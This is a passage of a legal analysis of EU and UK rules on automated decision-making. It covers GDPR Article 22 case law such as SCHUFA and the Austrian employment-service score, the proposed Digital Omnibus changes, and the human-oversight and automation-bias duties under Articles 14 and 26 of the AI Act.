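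Advisers were to treat the result as a starting point for a conversation with the job seeker and had the final say on the group. They could also learn relevant things that the software ignored, such as motivation, debts, addiction and housing. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority nonetheless prohibited the system unless the service found a legal basis for it. It thought some decisions might rest on the profile alone, and argued that shorter consultations would lead advisers to adopt the calculated value routinely.

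The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It relied on the advisers' final say and on the service's binding guidelines and training. In its view, whether staff broke the rules and copied the score was a separate matter from whether the system was lawful. In the first Amsterdam judgment on Uber, the judges also accepted a description of the procedure.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), waited for the SCHUFA judgment and then set this decision aside. It held that the score could still be an automated decision even though advisers had the final say, because the lender in OQ's case had also had the final say. The guidelines and training might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but they did not rule out that the score was decisive.

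The AMS both produced the score and employed the advisers, whereas SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, but the judges did not discuss this difference. They applied the ruling's reasoning to a single organisation and asked only how much the score counted. On that approach, an adviser's review may not be enough even if the adviser questions the software and thinks about its answer. This is the most far-reaching application of the ruling to human review so far, and a court in another country could reasonably decline to follow it.

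The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the AMS score was decisive. The lower court had not established which other factors advisers would consider, how much weight those factors had, or how advisers were supposed to use the result. The lower court also had to examine whether any legal basis met Article 22's requirements, since the statute governing the employment service contained no suitable provision.

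The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the employment service and annulled the ban more than five years after the authority had imposed it, according to *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a regional news report from VOL.AT. By then the service had deleted all the system's data and the project was over. The annulment alone does not make the advisers' planned review a model for others, because a court could annul the ban either by finding that the score was not decisive or by finding a sufficient legal basis.

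### How strong "strongly" has to be

The English version of the holding uses "strongly" to translate "maßgeblich", which is closer to "decisively". The German text is the authentic one because German was the language of the case. The English version also translates the same word as "determining" when it describes the score's role. A lender that glances at a score among many other papers is therefore probably outside the ruling.

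The score need not be the only factor, though, since it wasn't in OQ's case. The Court relied on what happens to people with insufficient scores, which can differ sharply from what happens to applicants in general. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications.

| | Applications | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 200 | 196 | 4 |
| High score | 800 | 240 | 560 |

The bank refused 98% of applicants with low scores, who are the people in OQ's position. It could still argue that its employees used a good deal of judgement, because they refused 240 people whom the score favoured, and score and outcome agreed in only 756 of the 1,000 cases. But something other than the score led to those 240 refusals, so it would be hard to treat the score as the decision against those applicants.

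Even a 98% refusal rate does not prove that the score caused the refusals. Low scores often go with missed payments, which an employee would also see in the bank statements. To test this, the bank could hide the score from its employees for a sample of files. If they still refused nearly all the low scorers, the score would have made little difference. The Court of Justice had no reason to consider this, because in such proceedings it takes the facts from the national court. Judges who apply the ruling to a particular lender do have to consider it. A refusal rate alone cannot prove the score's influence, for the same reason that an override rate cannot.

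### What a scorer can know about its clients

Whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends on how a bank uses the score. One bank might automatically refuse everyone below 90%, while another reads the whole application and treats the score as one item among many. OQ's score of 85.96% would be a decision at the first bank and probably not at the second. Pikamäe accepted this kind of result because he thought the answer depended on the circumstances and could not be categorical.

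In a Verfassungsblog commentary, Genicot welcomes the judgment but considers it hard to apply. A controller must tell people about solely automated decisions before it processes their data, and at that point a credit agency may not know how its clients will use the score. Lenders, employers and insurers all use credit scores. Genicot suggests that one solution would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision, and cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which agencies must disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

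This would be easier to administer, but it goes well beyond the judgment. Because Article 22 is a prohibition, an agency would then need an exception even for a score that no client relied on. The American law avoids this problem because it gives people the explanation regardless of who made the decision. EU legislators could do the same.

An agency also knows more about its clients than the objection suggests. According to LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), a regional court judgment, SCHUFA adjusts a person's basic score according to the client's industry and the kind of transaction planned. It therefore knows roughly what the score is for. It may not know what the client's employees do with the score, but it could ask about that in its contracts.

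German regional courts disagree about who must prove how a client used the score. The Bayreuth judges presumed that a score decisively influences a client who pays for it, and left the agency to rebut this. A Bamberg court took a similarly broad view in March 2025. It inferred from the score's commercial use and from letters from banks that the score was clearly a determining criterion, according to PayTechLaw's survey of the rulings, *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. It acknowledged that the score need not be the sole reason for a bank's decision.

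That January, the regional court of Nuremberg-Fürth had reached the opposite conclusion in *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025). It held that merely producing a score and passing it on is not an automated decision. Under its ruling, a score counts as one only if the recipient relies on it exclusively or decisively, without drawing on further information, and a court must examine this case by case. The condition about further information seems too strict, because the lenders described by the Wiesbaden court could consider other things, such as collateral, and the Court of Justice still found the score to be a decision.

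These differences determine who gets an explanation. LG München II, another regional court, dismissed a claim in its *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025) and held that an agency need not explain a score's logic where there is no decision under Article 22. Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) took a similar position on access requests in June 2026. It required findings about a specific automated decision and its effects on the person, and held that a possible effect is not enough.

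The presumption used in Bayreuth is the better approach. A refused applicant has no access to a bank's instructions or records, while the agency can ask the bank, its own client, for them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal put the burden on Uber for a similar reason. The agency can also rebut the presumption with evidence that a lender really does weigh each application. German law on this may soon be settled, or may already be. Dr. Datenschutz's *Shortnews im November 2026* (2026), a data protection news digest, lists an item on the SCHUFA score from the Federal Court of Justice, which is above the regional courts.

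### OQ's case after the ruling

The Wiesbaden court gave its final judgment on 19 November 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court found SCHUFA had violated OQ's right of access by not explaining which factors, with what weights, produced her 85.96% score. The court required the Hesse authority to make SCHUFA give her an individual explanation, since a general description of its method was not enough. The Court of Justice had meanwhile ruled in Case C-203/22 on how detailed such explanations must be.

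The outcome addresses the gap that the Wiesbaden judges identified in 2021, because OQ can now get the explanation from the company that calculated her score. She had asked the Hesse commissioner for help more than seven years earlier.

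## What follows when a decision counts as solely automated

A decision falls under Article 22 if its human review was only nominal. It can still be lawful, but the controller must show that one of the article's exceptions applies and that it provided the required safeguards. If a court finds that a bank employee confirmed loan refusals without reading the applications, the bank can still argue that an exception allowed it to refuse the loans automatically.

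A bank that regarded its employee as the decision-maker will probably not have told applicants that software decides, asked for their consent or given them a way to contest the result. If its decisions are later found to be solely automated, it may be too late to argue that an exception in Article 22 applies. A competitor that openly uses the same software with no employee involved may comply with the GDPR when this bank does not.

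### Contracts and legislation as grounds for automation

Article 22(2) allows a controller to make a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026).

The contract exception is difficult to apply because the automated decision must be "necessary" for the contract. A bank has to decide on an application before it can lend, but it is not obvious that software has to make the decision. The Article 29 Working Party read the exception narrowly in its guidelines, saying that a controller cannot use it if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal effectively. However, it accepted that high volume can make routine human involvement impractical, and gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications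 for a job and uses software to produce a shortlist. A bank that refuses 300 loans in three months, or about five per working day, could hardly argue that its volume makes human involvement impractical.

Credit agencies have a further problem, because SCHUFA had no contract with OQ. The English text refers to a contract with "a data controller", so an agency might try to rely on the applicant's contract with the lender. The German text uses "dem Verantwortlichen" ("the controller"), which suggests that the contract must be with whoever makes the automated decision. The SCHUFA judgment did not settle this, because the Wiesbaden court had raised only the exception for national law.

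Legislation can authorise an automated decision if it also lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows insurers to decide some claims automatically, such as when they grant the customer's request. A general statute that gives an agency its tasks may not be enough, as the Austrian employment service case showed.

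### What explicit consent requires

Article 4 of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. A clear action, such as choosing a setting, can express ordinary consent. Consent under Article 22 must be explicit, which the European Data Protection Board understands as an express statement. A customer who signs the sentence "I agree that software alone will decide on my application" gives explicit consent if the other conditions are also met, but one who only reads a notice about automated lending and carries on filling in the form does not.

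Consent is specific only if it covers this use of the data, so agreeing to a credit check is not enough. It is informed only if the applicant knows who will use the data and that no person will decide. Under Article 7, a request for consent in a longer document must also be clearly distinguishable from the rest, and the controller must be able to prove that the applicant consented.

Freedom of choice is probably the hardest condition for a lender to meet. If a bank rejects everyone who declines automation, an applicant who needs the money has little choice, and under Article 7 courts must take "utmost account" of such pressure when the processing is not necessary for the contract. The bank could solve this by offering a human decision on the same terms and within a reasonable time. An employer would have more difficulty showing that consent was free, because staff and job applicants may fear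 the consequences of saying no.

People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not undo an earlier lawful decision, but the bank cannot rely on the old consent for a new one. Under these conditions, the bank also cannot invoke consent later to defend nominal review, because applicants who believed that an employee would decide never agreed to an automated decision. A later section discusses whether a click on an AI agent's approval prompt can meet these conditions.

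### The limit for sensitive data

Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest that have a basis in law, so contract necessity alone is not enough. The controller must also have suitable safeguards in place.

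Article 22(4) can affect a lender that never asks about health or union membership, because bank statements show payments to clinics and trade unions. In Case C-184/20, the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the special categories of personal data include data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. Scoring software that reads every transaction could therefore fall under Article 22(4), depending on how it uses the payment data.

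### Human review after the decision

If the bank relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to safeguard the applicant's rights. At a minimum, the applicant must be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the bank relies on legislation instead, that legislation must contain the safeguards.

Human intervention after a decision can be as superficial as nominal review before it. Suppose a customer complains about a bank's refusal, and an employee reruns the software, sees the same score and confirms the refusal without reconsidering the application. The Working Party's guidelines set much the same standard for this reviewer as for one who acts before the decision, and add that the reviewer should consider any new information from the customer. A bank that only reruns the software breaches Article 22(3), even if the contract exception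 permitted the original refusal.

The later review does have some advantages, because the employee sees fewer files and can hear the customer's side. Suppose 15 of the 300 refused customers contest the result. Giving each complaint two hours would take the employee 30 hours, whereas giving every refusal two hours would take 600. With only 15 complaints to review, the bank would struggle to use its workload as an excuse for carelessness.

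But review on request helps only those who ask for it. If 30 of the 300 refusals were wrong and one in five of the people wrongly refused complained, a perfect reviewer would correct six mistakes and leave 24 in place. Some of the others may never complain because they do not know that software made the decision, or why it refused them.

### What the bank must explain

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require controllers to tell people about solely automated decision-making, and Article 15 lets people ask about it. Under all three, the controller must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the person. Rijo notes that most people discover an automated decision through an Article 15 access request.

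The Court of Justice explained this duty on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK wanted to know how the agency had reached that result, and the agency invoked trade secrets.

The Court held that a controller must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. A bank might tell a customer that the application would have succeeded if they had not missed two payments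 last year.

A controller cannot refuse outright to explain a decision because the explanation would reveal trade secrets. It has to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation.

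Such an explanation also makes it harder for the bank to give a nominal answer to a complaint. A customer who learns that two missed payments led to the refusal may be able to prove that the bank recorded them by mistake. An employee who confirms the refusal without looking at that proof has not considered all the relevant data.

### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission wants to make the contract exception easier to use. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* records that the Commission proposed a package of changes to EU data law on 19 November 2025. The package is not yet law and is separate from the regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

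The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft of 20 February, reproduces the Commission's wording. This wording would replace the right that opens Article 22 with a rule that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

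AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the new opening as a move away from the general ban. That overstates its effect, because "only where" still forbids every decision outside the exceptions. The added words about contracts matter more. The Commission also merged two paragraphs of Article 22 without updating the paragraph references in the rules on safeguards and sensitive data, an error the Council's negotiators later corrected.

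The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they opposed the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the opinion influenced the Council's second draft generally, but the new text of Article 22 came from requests by several governments.

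The February draft apparently dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this. In April, Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's meetings, brought back a weaker amendment. According to the explanatory note, the amendment kept the prohibition, the reference to a right and the GDPR's wording of the three exceptions. The statement that automation can be "necessary" even if a person could decide went into Recital 38 instead.

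The Council of the EU kept that approach in its draft of 21 May. Recital 38 says that a controller is not prevented from automating a decision just because a human could make it, and that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the least intrusive. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that member states discussed the draft on 27 May.

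Agreement took several more months. Member states' ambassadors were due to approve a text in the summer, but the item disappeared from their agenda, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*. Ireland, the next country to chair the Council, then took over the negotiations, the same article reports. The Council announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) ("More AI training, less data protection"), though the German objections Rudl describes were mainly about cookies.

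White's summary of the October position covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but not Article 22. Negotiators had five months to change the May wording, so that wording is a guide to the governments' thinking but does not reliably show what they finally agreed.

Parliament has not adopted a position. Two of its committees had a draft report by the summer, but the political camps were still far apart in early October, according to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Rudl expects a common position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council would then negotiate the final text, so Article 22 will stay as it is for some time.

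### When a person could have decided

There is a good argument for the change. A person could in principle take almost any decision about a loan, and even the Working Party's employer with tens of thousands of applications could hire more recruiters. If the option of using people were enough to make automation unnecessary, the contract exception would cover almost nothing, which lawmakers presumably did not intend. A clear rule would also spare companies from guessing how many applications are too many for their staff.

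In a position paper, EDRi (2026) argues that the Commission's version would give controllers much more discretion. It warns that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention a formality.

Recital 38's wording supports part of this criticism, because it compares automated solutions only with each other. If two scoring programs work equally well, the bank must choose the less intrusive one, but it need not ask whether an employee could do the job. "Necessary" would then mostly exclude decisions that the contract does not require at all. A lender always has to decide whether to lend, so it would easily pass that test.

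The change might still reduce nominal review. A bank that can lawfully automate its refusals has less reason to pay someone to click "confirm". It would also have to tell customers that software decides and give them a real review on request. Customers get neither from a bank that pretends its employee decides. Those whose applications a diligent employee now reads have the most to lose, because their bank could remove that employee and wait for complaints, which most people who are wrongly refused might never make.

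It therefore matters whether the rule ends up in the article or in a recital. Judges would have to apply the Commission's clause as law. A recital would only guide them, so they could more easily hold that a bank with five refusals a day does not need to automate them. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the Council's drafting in general for this kind of shift, arguing that shorter articles and longer recitals give regulators more power to interpret the law. For Article 22, though, some room for interpretation seems better than a clause that treats a small lender the same as a recruiter with tens of thousands of applications.

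### The British alternative

The UK has gone further than the Commission proposes. On 5 February 2026, according to Rijo, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and made most significant automated decisions lawful, subject to safeguards. A British bank, for example, no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract, that legislation authorises it or that the customer explicitly consented. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data.

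Article 22C requires the bank to give customers information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards resemble those in Article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR, but in the UK they apply to all significant automated decisions and are the customer's main protection.

Article 22B still restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data. A company may make such a decision if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind it. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law, and there must also be a substantial public interest.

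| | Starting point | Does it matter that a person could have decided? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Yes, on the Working Party's narrow reading of "necessary" | In force |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Permitted only under the three exceptions | No, under the article itself | Proposed |
| Council draft, May 2026 | Prohibited, with three exceptions | No, according to a recital | Superseded by the October position |
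| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Permitted with safeguards, except for some uses of data | No, for most decisions | In force |

A British bank whose employee only nominally reviews its refusals can still break the law. If nobody meaningfully considered the refusals, they were solely automated, and the bank owed its customers the safeguards in Article 22C. If the bank believed its employee was deciding, it may have provided none of them. It could correct this by adding the safeguards, but a bank in the EU would also need to qualify for an exception.

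### Whether "solely" changes its meaning

The Commission's proposal and the Council's May draft would both change when a controller may leave a decision to software. But they keep the phrase "based solely on automated processing" and do not define "solely" or specify how much human review is enough. The Working Party's test and the court rulings on nominal review would therefore remain as relevant as they are now.

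The UK's "meaningful human involvement" test largely codifies regulators' existing interpretation, but ministers can make regulations about it, so the UK and EU tests could still diverge.

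## What the AI Act requires for human oversight

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how much a person contributed to a particular decision. Article 14 of the AI Act applies earlier, when a company designs the software. The company that sells the bank its loan-scoring system can breach Article 14 if, for example, the screen gives the bank's employee no practical way to disagree, even if the system has never produced a bad recommendation.

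### The five paragraphs of Article 14

Paragraph 1 sets the general duty to design for effective oversight, including by providing appropriate "human-machine interface tools". For the loan software, that probably means a screen that shows enough of the application to judge the recommendation and offers a choice other than "confirm".

Under paragraph 2, oversight matters most where risks to health, safety or fundamental rights remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The paragraph covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. Software designers know that busy people click through repetitive screens, so there is a good argument that providers must plan for an employee who confirms without reading, although the text does not mention that case.

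Under paragraph 3, the measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software company can build in an override button, but it can only recommend a daily limit on files per employee, which the bank has to enforce. Paragraph 1 makes it risky for a provider to rely mostly on its instruction manual, because a manual can't help an employee whose screen doesn't show the applicant's income.

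Paragraph 4 lists five things that people overseeing a system must be able to do. The right-hand column gives examples from the loan case.

| Point | What overseers must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and notice anomalies | Know that the score is less reliable for applicants with a short credit history |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that a long run of good recommendations makes the next one easier to accept unread |
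| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 85% describes how a group of similar people behaved |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve a loan that the software recommends refusing |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Halt the scoring when everyone from one postcode suddenly fails |

The provider has to enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate", but paragraph 4 does not oblige the overseer to use it. An employee who understands the score, knows about automation bias and has a working override button can confirm 300 refusals in a row, and the software company may still have met every point.

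Paragraph 5 is stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as identifying faces in a crowd by comparing them with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires a human check before the deployer acts on the system's output.

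The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who simply trusts the first catches no extra errors. If two people each missed one false match in five, both would miss only one in 25 if they judged independently, but still one in five if the second deferred to the first. Uber also required two employees to agree before it deactivated a driver, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not persuaded that their review was real.

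The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exemption may remove the second check where mistakes do the most harm.

The European Commission publishes a consolidated text of the Act that marks the changes made in 2026, and it shows none in Article 14.

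### What "to remain aware" requires

Point (b) comes closest to addressing nominal review, but its wording is weak. Providers only have to enable overseers, through the system and its documentation, to be aware of a "possible tendency" to rely on the output automatically or too much. The provision does not require overseers to resist this tendency. It also does not require providers to reduce automation bias or to show that overseers make good decisions, for example by proving that they catch a certain share of errors.

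The word "remain" suggests that awareness has to last for as long as a person oversees the system, so a single slide in an induction course would probably not be enough. The provision applies "in particular" to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, as the loan software does.

People who know about a bias may still fail to avoid it, and the next section examines the evidence on whether awareness helps. A bank can also reduce over-reliance without making employees more aware of it, for example by giving each of them fewer files. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, therefore criticise the provision for covering only awareness. They suggest that its cautious wording may reflect the state of the science, because psychologists are still working out what causes automation bias in people who use AI and what helps against it.

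They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat point (b) as a duty to print a warning. They respond that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider must check whether its measures actually make people aware of automation bias. This is convincing, because a pop-up that every user dismisses unread doesn't make anyone aware of it. In their conclusion, they also argue that if awareness turns out not to be enough, providers would have to adopt measures that counteract the bias itself. That is harder to derive from the text, because "effectively" describes the oversight that the design must make possible, and the drafters chose the word "aware" when they dealt with automation bias specifically.

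### Why the Act names only this bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. People who oversee AI are also prone to other biases, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate.

The drafting history explains little about why the Act mentions automation bias. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already mentioned it. A European Parliament opinion had warned, referring to experiments, that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, but the recitals of the final Act do not repeat this.

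Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the focus on automation bias makes sense if lawmakers were willing to tolerate human mistakes as long as those mistakes did not hand decisions over to machines. On this view, wrongly rejecting the software's advice is less serious than wrongly following it. This explanation fits the history of Article 22, which goes back to the Commission's fear in 1992 that decision-makers would abdicate responsibility to computers, but it is still a guess because nobody recorded the lawmakers' motives.

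The choice could lead employees to overrule the software too often, because a provider worried about point (b) might design it to warn them repeatedly that its recommendations may be wrong. Suppose that 30 of the bank's 300 recommended refusals are wrong, and that an employee who has read many such warnings overturns 60 of the 300, including 25 of the wrong ones. Only five people are then wrongly refused a loan, but the bank also lends to 35 people it should have refused, some of whom will fall into debt they cannot repay. Point (b) addresses the wrongful refusals and has no counterpart for the wrongful approvals.

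### What deployers must do under Article 26(2)

Article 14 binds providers. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets out the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and authority also appear in the Article 29 Working Party's test for meaningful review. Article 26 adds training and support, but the Act does not define any of the four terms. Support could reasonably include enough time, access to a specialist and a manager who does not penalise disagreement with the software.

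Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. The bank can therefore decide how many employees review loans and how many files each one gets, as long as the reviewers still have the support they need. Giving one person 100 long files a day would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 2.

Article 26(2) requires that the person who oversees a high-risk system be competent. This duty is firmer than the general one on AI literacy, which applies to all providers and deployers. The amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), reduced the literacy duty to taking measures that "support the development" of staff knowledge, with no guarantee of any particular level. The wording of Article 26(2) is unchanged in the consolidated text of July 2026, which Eduverse's *Obligations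 of providers and deployers* reproduces.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose and no shorter than six months. That minimum is short for anyone who wants to challenge a decision later, since such disputes can last for years, as OQ's did over her SCHUFA score, which took more than seven.

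Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that this division of labour does not match the causes of automation bias. In the psychological research they review, the factors include tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability for results, the social environment and interface design. A software company controls the interface and the manual, while the bank controls most of the rest. Yet point (b) appears only among the provider's obligations, because the Act follows EU product safety law, which concentrates on whoever makes the product.

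They propose to close the gap by interpreting "necessary" training and support under Article 26(2) in light of Article 14. Deployers would then also have to make overseers aware of automation bias, as far as they control its causes. No court has ruled on this reading, but it is sensible, since training that left out the one bias the Act names could hardly cover everything necessary.

DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's article, describes a common way for a deployer's own rules to introduce bias. If employees have to justify disagreeing with the system but not agreeing with it, they come to accept its output routinely, and in a busy office the support tool ends up making the decisions. The software may cause this by opening a compulsory text box only when someone clicks "override". A bank can cause it with any software by asking staff to explain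 every override to a manager.

A bank can also become a provider. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a post on the law blog Data Protection Report, says this happens when an organisation puts its own name or trade mark on another company's high-risk system. The bank is then responsible for the system's design under Article 14 as well as for its own staff under Article 26.

### Why a breach is hard to prove

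Awareness is a state of mind. Courts establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that automation bias will be easy to establish. One wrong decision rarely shows it, because a careful person can make the same mistake. Psychologists usually demonstrate the bias in experiments with many decisions, and recreating a workplace as an experiment after the event would be slow and expensive. A standard test for individuals might help one day, but researchers still disagree about how well the best-known test for unconscious social bias predicts behaviour.

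Often there is also no agreed correct answer to measure the overseer against. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues in which software selects candidates for interview. The provider treats the result as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software picks three women and four men. The women's selection rate (30%) is 75% of the men's (40%), so the result is unfair by the provider's own measure.

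The person overseeing the selection could still reasonably consider it fair, because with so few candidates, one more woman would raise the ratio from 75% to 100%. EU discrimination law also depends more on context than on a fixed statistical threshold. If the overseer accepts the list, an outsider cannot easily tell whether that was independent judgement or automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, experts will have to assess the conditions in which overseers worked. An expert could read what the provider told overseers about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. Time stamps like those from the bank's eight-second reviews can be strong evidence that nobody was paying attention, but they are weaker evidence against the provider, because the bank's workload may have been the cause.

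The other points in paragraph 4 are easier to enforce, so authorities may well start with them. An inspector can check whether a system has a working override and stop function, or whether the manual describes its known weaknesses, without finding out what any employee was thinking.

The Act's coverage also has a gap, because providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the Annex III exemption. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on exempt tools too, a risk that the exemption criteria leave out. They would require providers to check for automation bias before claiming the exemption.

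### What the Spanish guide and the draft standard add

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to Article 14 that gives one of the more concrete accounts of what companies could do. The guide, which is not legally binding, came out of a Spanish pilot scheme for testing compliance with the Act. AESIA revised it on 10 December 2025. Its two invented examples are an insulin pump that proposes doses and a system that proposes how much social aid a family should receive.

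AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode to counter automation bias. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer runs it to see whether staff notice. In the insulin case, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor should recognise the error, mark it and enter the right dose. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. Deployers can use the mode before putting the system into service and later to train staff.

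Testing reviewers with planted errors avoids disputes about the correct answer, because the tester already knows which outputs are wrong. It also produces a detection rate, which is far more informative than an override rate. However, people behave differently in tests. A bank that hides ten bad recommendations among 50 practice files learns whether an employee *can* recognise them, but less about whether the same employee will notice a single bad one among 50 real files late on a Friday.

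AESIA also recommends training that ends with an assessment, and keeping a record of both the action the system proposed and the one the person took. For high-risk uses, it generally advises that a person validate each action before it takes effect. It is wary of checking only after the system has acted, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

The guide goes beyond the law here. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve individual outputs, except under its rule on biometric identification, and paragraph 3 lets the form of oversight vary with the risk. AESIA acknowledges that validating every action is often impossible at high volumes. A deployer that followed the guide's advice without hiring enough reviewers could easily end up with review in name only.

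More authoritative detail should come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still in development when AESIA revised its guide, and the amending regulation of July 2026 cites the delay in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

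Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Providers would then have to keep up with new findings, perhaps using a checklist verified by psychologists. Testing every oversight arrangement for bias might be ideal, but they expect little willingness to bear the cost. They also warn that industry interests can capture standard-setting. Outsiders have found the process hard to follow, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make it more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

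The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with whether a system is high-risk, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes, so they do not explain human oversight. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists further guidelines that the Commission planned for 2026, on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. The amending regulation now expressly requires the Commission to cover Article 26 in its guidelines.

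The EDPS has issued a checklist on human intervention for the EU's own institutions. According to DLA Piper, it covers scenario-based training, decision logs, reviews after failures and the authority to suspend a system. It also recommends tracking how many errors reviewers detect, which AESIA's forced errors would make possible.

### Dates and penalties

According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, Articles 14 and 26 apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

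Many existing systems will remain outside the rules for longer. If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Under the regulation's preamble, this also covers later copies of the same type and model. A bank could therefore buy loan software in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 if the software company first sold the identical system before December 2027. Companies update software often, so disputes about which updates are "significant" seem likely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

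Under the amendment, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery legislation by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit the oversight requirements where product safety law already gives the same protection.

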